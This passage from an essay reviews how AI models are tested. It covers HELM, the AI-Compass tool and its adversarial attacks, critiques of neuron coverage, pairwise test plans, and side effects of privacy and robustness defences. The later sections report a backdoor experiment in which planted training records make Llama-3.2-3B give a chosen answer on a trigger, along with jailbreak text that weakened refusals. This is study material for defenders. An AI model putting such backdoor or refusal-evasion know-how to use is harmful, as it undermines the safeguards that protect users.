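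*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a separate benchmark, ran 24 models through five existing sets of safety tests, each with its own prompts. By then HELM was more a family of leaderboards running on the same software than a grid. The project's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* (Stanford CRFM), lists later papers that used the software to test models on images, audio and medical tasks. Stanford CRFM added *HELM Arabic* in 2025 and reported in June 2026 that a bug had affected the first version of that leaderboard. Shared software makes results comparable, but one bug can affect many of them.

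HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code working as best they can but will not add features or put new evaluations on the leaderboards. The policy warns that scenarios may break as outside APIs change. The recorded answers are still useful, however. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a page in a database of test results, reuses the answers that 81 models gave in HELM Safety to 100 blunt requests for harmful help. The page marks that benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

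### AI-Compass and its five modules

AI-Compass, the tool by Zhu and colleagues, examines the inside of the network as well as its answers, so most of it needs white-box access. It has five modules:

- Basic metrics, such as accuracy, precision and recall.
- Basic mutants, which repeat those metrics after changes to the data, such as noise, cropping, missing data or wrong labels.
- Robustness analysis, which runs eleven attacks and reports the attack success rate.
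- Interpretability, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an answer.
- Neuron analysis, which removes part of the network and measures how much accuracy it loses.

The simplest of the attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The altered image is

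x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount ε. If gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i, the loss rises by approximately ε · Σ|gᵢ|. Each term is tiny, but even a small colour photograph has thousands of pixel values, and the changes all raise the loss, so a change that nobody can see may change the model's answer.

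FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the original image. If the loss surface is curved, that direction may soon stop being the best one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), another attack in the module, therefore takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient each time, and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the allowed distance from the original.

Gradients can also help explain an answer, but using them directly can mislead. Suppose a classifier's score depends on the brightness x of one patch according to F(x) = min(2x, 1), so the score rises until the patch is half bright and then stays at 1. At full brightness the gradient is zero, which suggests that the patch doesn't matter, although it produced the entire score.

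Integrated gradients, one of the methods in AI-Compass, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image b, for example a black one, to the real image. The contribution of pixel j is

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα.

In the example, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 1. The patch's contribution is (1 − 0) · 1 = 1, which is the whole score.

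AI-Compass checks such explanations with two further numbers, the insertion score and the deletion score. Each is usually defined as the model's average confidence as the pixels change. For the insertion score, AI-Compass adds pixels to an empty image in order of their supposed contribution, largest first. If the explanation is good, confidence should rise quickly, so a high score is better. For the deletion score, it removes pixels from the full image in the same order. Confidence should then fall quickly, so a low score is better. Zhu and colleagues use these scores to compare models, and treat a model with better scores as more interpretable.

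The neuron module uses pruning, which removes the weights that an algorithm ranks as least important. Optimal Brain Damage, for example, estimates that removing a weight u raises the error by ½hu², where h measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. AI-Compass doesn't retrain the network after pruning. If accuracy stays about the same, the removed weights were redundant.

### ResNet-50 against VGG-16

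The main experiment compares two older image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the central results. Taylor and Greg-2 are two of the four pruning algorithms.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy with added noise | 38.0% | 39.7% |
| Average success of white-box attacks (lower is better) | 92.8% | 91.4% |
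| Average insertion score (higher is better) | 0.187 | 0.145 |
| Average deletion score (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy after Taylor removes 50% of weights | 5.5% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy after Greg-2 removes 50% of weights | 77.9% | 70.9% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 is better in every respect except robustness. Their tables clearly support this for accuracy, but for few other properties.

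VGG-16's advantage in robustness is only 1.4 percentage points, and it shrinks to 0.3 points without one attack, C&W. Another attack, PGD, succeeds more than 99% of the time against both models, so it would be more accurate to say that neither is robust.

Zhu and colleagues also write that VGG-16 did consistently better against attacks built on a different model. Whether their table supports this depends on what its rows name. If each row names the model under attack, VGG-16 does better on average, though not against every attack. If each row names the model on which the attack was built, as in their table for object detection, then attacks built on VGG-16 fool ResNet-50 49% of the time and attacks built on ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 55% of the time, which would make ResNet-50 the more robust of the two.

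On interpretability, the text reports a higher insertion score and a lower deletion score for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16, both of which would favor ResNet-50. The table also shows a higher insertion score for ResNet-50, but it shows a higher deletion score with all nine explanation methods, so VGG-16 does better on one of the two measures.

The two scores may disagree because ResNet-50 is simply more confident than VGG-16 at every stage. That would raise its average on both scores, however good the explanations were, and both averages are roughly 30% higher than VGG-16's. Zhu and colleagues did not test this possibility, but it would also fit their results after pruning 35% and 40% of the weights. VGG-16 then had the higher insertion score, and they judged it the more interpretable model. At those levels, most of the pruning algorithms had damaged ResNet-50 badly. Taylor, for instance, had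 cut its accuracy to 61% at the 40% level. I'd expect such damage to make the model less confident, which could lower its insertion score without making its explanations worse.

There is a similar problem with the pruning results, from which Zhu and colleagues infer that ResNet-50 has fewer redundant neurons than VGG-16. The 5.5% figure comes from a single algorithm, Taylor. Greg-2 removed just as many of ResNet-50's weights with a loss of only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for VGG-16. At least half of ResNet-50's weights are therefore dispensable if the right ones are removed, and Taylor's result mostly reflects a poor selection of weights.

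Two of the mutation tests provide no information about either model. Shuffling the data left every figure unchanged because a classifier handles each image separately. The label-error test changes the labels but not the images. Precision fell to 90% of its original value for both models, as it would if about a tenth of the labels were wrong. Zhu and colleagues still use this figure to represent the whole mutation module in their overall five-point scoring, so precision in effect counts twice.

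They also tested two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and each did worse against attacks built on it. Under attacks built on Faster R-CNN, average precision was 0.238 for RetinaNet and 0.153 for Faster R-CNN. Under attacks built on RetinaNet, it was 0.146 for RetinaNet and 0.277 for Faster R-CNN. They concluded that RetinaNet is more robust, but only the first comparison supports this.

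The tool can still be useful, because its measurements can be correct even where the conclusions are not. But the title calls AI-Compass comprehensive, and the tool has no module for fairness or privacy, so the hospital would still need other tools for both. Zhu and colleagues also write that, as far as they know, existing tools can test robustness, interpretability or neurons only individually. But by October 2021, AITEST could already test both the robustness and the interpretability of a classifier for tables. It had no neuron analysis, so the combination in AI-Compass may still have been new.

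### Breadth against depth

Critics can object that integrated tools test each property less thoroughly than single-purpose tools do. A team that maintains dozens of tests has less time for each, and users will often run them on default settings. When this results in weak attacks, a model looks more robust than it is.

Results from the integrated tools show how large this effect can be. In the tests by Haldar and colleagues, a classifier of small photographs kept an accuracy between 82% and 91% under the eleven fixed image changes, but the search-based attack in the same tool cut it to 9%. In AI-Compass, FGSM fooled ResNet-50 79% of the time and PGD fooled it 99.99% of the time, so a tester who ran only FGSM would wrongly believe that the model withstands about a fifth of attacks.

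A weak attack can also put models in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues ran five attacks on two text classifiers whose accuracy was almost identical, at 84%. These are the success rates:

| Attack | TextCNN | AB-LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 86.5% | 48.9% |
| PGD | 86.4% | 99.8% |
| Average of all five | 84.9% | 83.4% |

The best attack against AB-LSTM almost always works, and real attackers can choose their method. Yet AB-LSTM looks much more robust under MI-FGSM and slightly more robust on average. Averaging over more attacks would still obscure this weakness, because the weak attacks offset the strong one.

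Kaiyom and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They took a set of harmful requests and added text that an automated search had found effective at getting past refusals. Across nine models, safety scores were 25.9% worse on average. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 0.913 to 0.625, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.849 to 0.765, leaving GPT-4o mini with the higher score. Kaiyom and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark lacks "sufficient depth for each risk" and cannot certify a model as safe.

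These examples support the objection only in part. AITEST and AI-Compass each included the strong attack as well as the weak one, so breadth did not prevent the developers from including it. Zhu and colleagues left the attacks on their default settings, but users can change those. The more serious limit is that some attacks have to be designed for the model being tested, as with the privacy defences that Aerni and colleagues re-examined, and developers cannot design an attack for a defence they have never seen.

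The usual reply is that specialists can write the tests while others build a common framework that standardizes the model version, the settings and the format of the results. Many of the parts already exist. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, a 2025 paper on assessing trustworthiness, lists AIF360 for fairness, ART for attacks, AIX360 for explanations and UQ360 for uncertainty.

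AITEST was an early attempt at a shared framework for specialist tests. Outside groups can develop and host their own testing programs, and adding a property requires new database entries instead of new code. The framework queries the model for these programs, so they never receive the client's login details. This protects the client, but it also limits the programs to black-box tests, which rules out gradient attacks.

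Newer tools mostly follow the same idea but concentrate on language models. *TRUSTVIS* (2025) uses attacks to test whether a model stays safe, and lets users upload their own datasets. *aiXamine* (2026) runs nine test services on one platform, including ones for privacy and fairness, while Amulet brings together attacks and defences for classifiers.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the plug-in reply. The framework covers eight dimensions, including robustness, fairness and oversight. Each type of system keeps its own metrics, and the framework converts the results into common performance bands, with uncertainty estimates and a link back to the evidence. Raza and colleagues have not yet validated it in real deployments.

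Translating results into bands could again hide how thoroughly a model was tested. A model that survived FGSM on default settings could end up in the same robustness band as one that survived a month of work by a specialist. The link to the evidence would help only if the evidence recorded which attacks the testers tried, with what settings and access, and if the reader looked it up.

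## What it means to have covered a model's behaviour

A tool could run strong tests for every property and still try only a small part of what a model can do. In ordinary software, the standard measure for this problem is code coverage, the share of a program's statements that run during at least one test. If a hospital's booking program has 1,000 statements and the tests run 900 of them, a fault in the other 100 cannot have shown up, so the programmers know what to test next. Stricter versions count the branches at each decision, or whole paths through the program.

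High code coverage is less informative than low coverage, because a statement that works in one test can fail on another input. Researchers disagree about how much high coverage is worth. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, treat it as established that higher coverage correlates with better software. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, cite a 2014 study that found no strong correlation between coverage and how well a set of tests finds faults.

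Code coverage is almost useless for measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program that runs the hospital's classifier multiplies pixel values by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and repeats this for each layer. It runs the same statements on different numbers whether the image shows a healthy chest or a collapsed lung. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) fed ten random inputs to each of 15 networks and reached 100% code coverage for every network.

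### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of statements. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a single number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

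N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, t the threshold, and out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x, scaled between 0 and 1 within each layer. Suppose a toy network has six neurons, of which four have activations above 0 and one of those four is above 0.75. Coverage is then 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75. The tester needs every neuron's activation, so the hospital could not calculate coverage through the vendor's API.

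The reasoning was that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, so a neuron that never becomes active represents an untested learned rule. Pei and colleagues gave some evidence for this. In one network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. On average, two images of the same handwritten digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46.

By this measure, ordinary test sets often left many neurons uncovered. At a threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs covered between 0.3% and 33% of a network's neurons. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The full test set for a detector of malicious PDF files, however, covered 100%.

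The tool DeepXplore looks for inputs that activate new neurons and also make several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement serves as the oracle, since at least one of the networks must be wrong. The tool found thousands of such inputs. One driving network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guard rail, when the tool darkened the image slightly.

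These finds are not by themselves evidence that neuron coverage helps, because the tool was also searching directly for disagreement. Pei and colleagues ran it three times with and without the coverage goal. Adding the goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point and made the images more varied, but the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. They considered the variety more valuable, since many disagreements can have the same cause. *DeepTest* (2017) offered separate support by finding that coverage in driving networks changed with the steering angle, so it could roughly measure how diverse a set of tests was.

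### The case against it

The first difficulty is that the result depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage that unaltered test images gave at four thresholds. These are three of their networks:

| Network | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCNet5 (478 neurons) | 96% | 61% | 15% | 4% |
| ResNet56 (532,490 neurons) | 95% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
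| DenseNet121 (563,210 neurons) | 96% | 13% | 1% | 0.2% |

A tester could report that the same images covered nearly all of DenseNet121 or almost none of it, depending on the threshold they chose, and no fact about the network makes one threshold correct.

With a low threshold, full coverage takes very little testing. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) describes a demonstration by other researchers in which 25 MNIST images, with small random values added, were enough to reach 100% coverage. If the threshold is high, low coverage may mean that the tests missed something or that no realistic image would activate the uncovered neurons that strongly. An unexecuted statement in a program can also be unreachable, but a programmer can usually find out by reading the code.

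Researchers then tested, in several studies, whether coverage correlates with properties that matter to testers. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it on the results of each attack, producing 100 models in all. They compared eight coverage measures with two measures of robustness and found that the correlation was limited and that raising coverage did not help make a model more robust.

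Yan and colleagues enlarged the training set of each of eight image classifiers in ten steps. At each step, they added 250 altered images chosen to raise coverage and retrained the model. If coverage worked for networks as they believed it did for software, each retrained model should have been more robust than the last. Coverage rose throughout, but none of their measures of robustness improved steadily, and most correlations were low. One coverage measure, which counts distinct patterns among the most active neurons, grew almost in a straight line with the number of images, whether or not those images fooled the model, so it was close to a count of the test inputs.

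Their strongest evidence against neuron coverage came from attacks they designed to change coverage as little as possible, which still fooled the models almost every time. A tester could therefore cover a set of neurons and see correct answers, even though many other inputs that activate the same neurons would produce wrong ones. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that coverage is useful if inputs that exercise the same part of a program tend to succeed or fail together, an assumption that fails for deliberately altered inputs.

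Harel-Canada and colleagues tested directly whether neuron coverage is linked to finding defects. They took two standard attacks and added a term that rewards more evenly spread activations, which raises coverage. They varied the settings on eight networks to produce 2,095 sets of tests. They calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attack success rate, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative, mostly weakly.

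Some of the negative correlations are probably a product of the method, because the added term competes with the attack for the same small changes to the image. Average attack success fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. The correlations therefore don't show that coverage itself hides defects. But Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined tests that DeepXplore and DeepTest had generated, and found no strong positive link between coverage and defects in those either. Some of the generated driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels.

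The researchers also found an easy way to raise neuron coverage, because images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits. When they altered a balanced set of 300 digits to increase coverage, it rose by about 40%, and the network classified 45% of the altered images as 8s. The new tests therefore exercised a narrower range of answers despite their higher coverage.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the earlier results were favourable probably because the search for adversarial inputs found the faults, with high coverage as a by-product. Yan and colleagues' retraining results fit this in part. Models retrained on coverage-guided images got almost no answers right under the PGD attack. Retraining against PGD itself raised accuracy under that attack to between 10% and 51%, but mostly failed to help against the coverage-guided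 images, which used changes such as blur and rotation. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated Yan and colleagues' study and confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones.

Almost all of this evidence treats deliberately altered images as the defects, so it mainly shows that neuron coverage is a poor guide to resistance to manipulation. It is less informative about ordinary mistakes on ordinary scans. The networks were classifiers and driving models, many of them small, and none of these studies measured coverage in a large language model.

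A more basic problem is that n neurons, each either on or off, have 2ⁿ possible patterns, but neuron coverage requires only that each neuron be on at least once. In the DeepXplore paper, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. The network mistakes a clown for a car because the clown has a red nose. They present this as the kind of error that low coverage misses, but a photograph of an ordinary face and a photograph of a red car would together cover both neurons without revealing the error. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that one image with both a vehicle and a stop sign would cover the neurons for both.

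### Finer measures and the 2026 review

Researchers responded with more detailed measures. One divides each neuron's range of activations into sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) tries to recover something like a program's paths. For each input, it identifies the neurons in every layer that contributed most to the answer, groups similar chains of these neurons, and measures how many different chains the tests exercise. Suppressing the outputs along these chains changed 98.9% of the network's answers on average, which suggests that the chains matter to its decisions. Among test sets of the same size, those with more natural errors also had higher coverage scores. This is better evidence than neuron coverage had, though it comes from the measure's designers.

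In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage (NLC), a measure that uses no thresholds. It adds up how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a coverage measure. Some of them had earlier designed a competing measure, but their main objection rests on simple arithmetic.

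Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The variance, which is the score for a single neuron, is 100. If two more tests give activations of +5 and −5, the score falls to 62.5, even though more testing has been done. Yuan and colleagues noticed this and proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The score rises from 25 to 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests come first, but stays at 100 if the +10 and −10 tests come first.

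Kim and colleagues also saw this effect in practice when they ran the same test images in 20 random orders and found that the score could differ by up to 10.42%. The last layer alone contributed more than 89% of the total score, so the rest of the network had little effect on it. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

From this, Kim and colleagues conclude that a coverage measure should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known upper limit. Code coverage and the original neuron coverage meet all three requirements because they count discrete items. But a network's activations are continuous, so someone has to decide where one item ends and the next begins, and the threshold table shows how much can depend on that choice. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure could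 meet the requirements without such choices.

They also distinguish coverage from the ability to find faults. A test set made up entirely of unusual cases may find many faults while covering little, and a broad set of routine cases may do the opposite. They recommend checking any proposed measure against real faults or faults that researchers introduce on purpose, but no comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet. Until a measure passes such a check, a vendor's report of 95% coverage of the classifier's neurons gives the hospital very little reason to trust the classifier.

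### Covering conditions

The alternative is to describe the situations in which people will use the model and cover those. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend using such measures, which do not depend on a network's structure, alongside structural ones. Structural measures can take a lot of computation to recalculate each time developers retrain a model, while the list of situations stays the same.

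Mani and colleagues' proposal lies between the two. They check that test images are spread evenly over the classes and that enough of them lie near the boundary between each pair of classes (for example, a 1 that looks like a 7). Two networks that did well on standard test sets lost more than 70% of their accuracy on sets built this way. Much of that drop comes from choosing difficult images, so it does not estimate how well the networks would perform in use, but it shows how few borderline cases a standard test set can contain. The method still needs the network's internal features to locate the boundaries.

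The hospital can write down conditions without any access to the network. Suppose its staff choose five factors with four values each:

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray machine | A | B | C | D |
| Patient's age | Under 40 | 40–59 | 60–79 | 80 or over |
| Position | Standing | Sitting | Lying flat | On one side |
| Image quality | Clear | Blurred | Grainy | Too dark |
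| Finding | Collapsed lung | Fluid around the lung | Pneumonia | Nothing urgent |

Five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Finding a scan for each and having radiologists label it would take a lot of work, and some combinations may be too rare to find. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of values from different factors appear together in at least one test. This makes sense if most failures depend on one or two factors, as the failure involving the clown's red nose did.

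Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so at least 16 tests are needed. Sixteen are also enough for five factors with four values each. Each cell in the plan below is one test. The row gives the machine, the column gives the age, and the three digits give the position, image quality and finding, numbered as above.

| | Under 40 | 40–59 | 60–79 | 80 or over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
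| Machine A | 1-1-1 | 2-2-2 | 3-3-3 | 4-4-4 |
| Machine B | 2-3-4 | 1-4-3 | 4-1-2 | 3-2-1 |
| Machine C | 3-4-2 | 4-3-1 | 1-2-4 | 2-1-3 |
| Machine D | 4-2-3 | 3-1-4 | 2-4-1 | 1-3-2 |

For example, the second test for machine B uses an overly dark scan of a standing patient aged 40 to 59 with pneumonia. The five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 possible pairs of values, which makes 160 pairs of values in total. Each test contains ten of these pairs of values, so the 16 tests contain 160, and each one appears exactly once.

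The plan guarantees that the classifier is tested on every pair, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier fails on each one. Machine B and a dark image occur together in only one test, so if the classifier gets 20% of such scans wrong, it still has an 80% chance of passing that test. Estimating the failure rate would take many scans for each pair. A failed test doesn't identify its cause either. Each single value appears in three other tests, so the hospital can check whether the classifier generally fails on dark images, for example. But the failed test contains ten pairs that appear in no other test, and any of them could be the cause.

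The plan also misses most failures that require particular values of three factors. There are ten ways to choose three of the five factors, each with 64 combinations of values, which makes 640 combinations. The 16 tests include 160 of these, or a quarter. Suppose the classifier misses a collapsed lung only when the patient is lying flat and the image is too dark. The plan has only one dark image of a patient lying flat, and that patient has fluid around the lung instead of a collapsed lung, so every test could pass. To include all combinations of three factors, the hospital would need at least 64 tests.

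Even so, this kind of coverage has an advantage over neuron coverage, because a person can understand what a gap means. If testers learn that no test covered machine C with patients over 80, they have a reason to find such a scan, but learning that neuron 4,117 never exceeded 0.75 usually doesn't give them a reason to find one.

### The list and what is missing from it

Pair coverage of 100% applies only to the listed factors. For example, the X-ray models that Sourget and colleagues tested did worse on collapsed lungs without a chest drain. This failure depends on a pair of conditions, a collapsed lung and no drain, which combinatorial testing is well suited to cover. But the hospital's staff did not list drains as a factor. All four scans of collapsed lungs in the plan could therefore come from patients who already have a drain. The hospital would then report that it had covered all 160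 pairs, even though it had tested no collapsed lungs without a drain.

A program can draw up part of the list. Kim and colleagues describe a method called input domain coverage. A second network learns the main ways images vary, and the tester measures how many combinations of these features the tests include. They report that the method's scores correlate strongly with finding faults. Such a method might pick up chest drains even if nobody had thought of them, but it can only learn features that vary in the images it receives. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine next year, a program that has only seen last year's scans will not include it in the list.

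The problem is harder for a language model that drafts radiology reports. Its testers could list the type of scan, the length of the patient's notes, the language and the wording of the request, but a user can type anything, so the list of factors has no natural end.

Every coverage percentage, including HELM's 96%, needs a total to divide by. Someone can count the entries on a list, but nobody knows how many ways the hospital's classifier can fail, so nobody can calculate what percentage of them the tests have covered. The hospital can publish its list of hazards and explain how its staff chose them, so that a radiologist who reads it can ask about chest drains.

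## How one property affects another

Suppose the hospital finds that small deliberate changes to a scan can hide a collapsed lung from the classifier, and the vendor retrains it to resist such changes. The new version does better on the robustness test. If premise (4) is right, the retraining may also have changed the classifier's privacy or fairness, for better or worse, so the old results for those properties may no longer hold.

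Two kinds of findings can seem to support this premise. A causal interaction is a change in one property caused by altering the model to improve another. Researchers look for one by testing the same model before and after the alteration, keeping everything else fixed. A correlation is a pattern across many models, such as a tendency for the more robust ones to be less private. Researchers usually report it as r, which runs from −1 (one score always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear pattern) to 1 (they rise together).

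These can point in opposite directions. In this invented example, three vendors retrain their classifiers against manipulation, and higher scores are better:

| Vendor | Robustness before | Privacy before | Robustness after | Privacy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 80 | 75 |

Robustness and privacy are perfectly correlated across the vendors (r = 1), both before and after retraining, perhaps because vendor C has more money and does everything better. But retraining lowered every vendor's privacy score by five points. The correlation is useful to a hospital choosing between finished products but misleading to a vendor deciding whether to retrain.

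### Overfitting and memorisation

In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) propose a common explanation for causal interactions: many defences change how closely a model fits its training data, and many attacks exploit that fit.

They distinguish overfitting from memorisation. A model overfits if it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record i in a training set S:

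mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on S is right about i] − Pr[a model trained on S without i is right about i].

Suppose one patient's heart is on the right side of the chest. If classifiers trained with that patient's scan label it correctly 95% of the time, and classifiers trained without it do so 30% of the time, then mem is 0.65. The classifier mostly gets this scan right because it was trained on it, and an attacker may be able to detect that the scan was in the training data. Duddu and colleagues built small artificial datasets to demonstrate that a model can memorise a few unusual records without overfitting.

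Private training, the standard way to achieve differential privacy, limits how far any one record can move the weights and adds noise at each step. This reduces memorisation, which makes membership inference harder. But a model may have to memorise unusual cases to get them right, so private training can reduce accuracy most for groups with few training records. Adversarial training, which teaches a model the correct answers for deliberately altered inputs, can weaken privacy. The model must also fit altered versions of its training records, which can make its behaviour on those records more distinctive.

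Duddu and colleagues surveyed published experiments on such side effects. The table gives the usual finding for some changes a vendor might make. Privacy here means resistance to membership inference.

| Change | Resistance to manipulation | Privacy | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Private training | Mostly worse | Better | Worse |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Worse | Worse | Better |
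| Publishing an explanation with each answer | Worse | Worse | Mixed |

The evidence is uneven. For example, the studies of adversarial training and fairness mostly measured gaps in accuracy between classes of image. For the hospital, this would be a gap between diagnoses, not between groups of patients.

The survey also includes a guideline for predicting untested interactions. It lists factors related to overfitting and memorisation, such as model size and the number of rare cases in the data. The user checks how each factor correlates with the defence and with the risk. If both correlations have the same sign, the defence should increase the risk. Otherwise, it should reduce it.

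This works less well when the factors disagree. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. Four suggest that adversarial training lowers the risk of membership inference, and two suggest that it raises the risk, as experiments have found. To get the right answer, the user has to know that one of those two matters most, namely how differently the model behaves on records inside and outside its training data. Duddu and colleagues rely on expert knowledge to identify the most important factor.

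They did test two new predictions, with some success. The first was that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from the model's outputs, but only if each record had few columns. On census data, the attacker's average error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 with 10 columns but barely changed with 20 or 30.

The second prediction was that explanations would leak facts about the training data as a whole. With 15 columns, an attacker who saw explanations made with integrated gradients (one of the methods in AI-Compass) could tell 81% of the time whether the training set was 50% or 10% women. With 35 columns, the attacker did no better than guessing. The experiment compared the attack with guessing, not with an attack on the model's ordinary answers, so it shows that explanations can leak this information but not that publishing them makes the leak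 worse.

Duddu and colleagues write that their framework "suggests correlation and not causation". They also list cases that the guideline cannot settle because too few factors apply, such as the effect of private training on attacks that tamper with the training data.

### Private training and planted records

Waheed and colleagues built Amulet to measure such side effects, and they later used it to test how private training affects a backdoor attack. In this attack, someone plants records in the training data that teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally. Private training is meant to protect the people in the data, so any effect on backdoors is unintended.

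They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to label sentences as positive or negative. They varied how many of the 67,349 training sentences the attacker had planted, and ran each configuration five times. The table shows how often the trigger worked. A smaller ε means stricter privacy.

| Planted records | Ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
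| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor with 67 planted records but made almost no difference with 3,367. A tester who tried only one of these numbers would conclude that private training is either an excellent defence against backdoors or a useless one.

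Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern by the way differential privacy weakens for groups. The definition given earlier covers training sets that differ in one record. Applying it k times, once for each of k records, gives

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

Planting a few records can't make a model that contains the backdoor much more likely, but this limit loosens as the number of planted records grows.

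This explains the direction of the result but not its size. With ε = 1 and k = 67, the factor e^(kε) is about 10²⁹. Since no probability can exceed 1, the formula had stopped ruling anything out long before the defence stopped working. The protection at 67 records must have come from how clipping and noise happen to affect a small cluster of unusual records, and a different model or attack could give a different result. According to Waheed and colleagues, some earlier experiments on simpler models found that private training made them easier to poison.

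Private training also lowered accuracy on normal sentences, by up to 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1. A vendor would usually have to accept this loss without knowing how many records an attacker had planted, and therefore which row of the table applied.

### Adversarial training, attribute inference and theft

Waheed and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training makes attribute inference easier. In this attack, someone uses a model's answers to guess a fact about a person, such as their race, that was not among the inputs. Duddu and colleagues had found two factors that suggested a lower risk, but they expected the result to depend on whether adversarial training increased or reduced differences in how the model treated groups.

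The experiments did not settle whether adversarial training makes it easier for an attacker to guess a person's race or sex. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex under the strongest adversarial training. Random guessing would give 50%. Waheed and colleagues regard changes of less than five points, or within one standard error, as not significant. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% and then fell back to 67.8% as the training got stronger, with standard errors of about three to six points, while accuracy for sex fell slightly.

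Another problem with the face experiment is that the defence barely worked. Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained model got 19% of answers right, compared with 17% for the ordinary one. Because the model never became robust, the experiment can't show much about the side effects of robustness.

Their third experiment concerned model theft, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers. They measured how often the copy agreed with the original and found that agreement often rose as adversarial training got stronger. They concluded that adversarial training may make theft easier. However, the table for this experiment has no figures for copies of ordinary models. Those figures appear in a separate experiment on whether removing unusual training records affects theft. Here they are together:

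| Data | Ordinary training | Weakest adversarial training | Strongest adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Faces | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Small colour photographs | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

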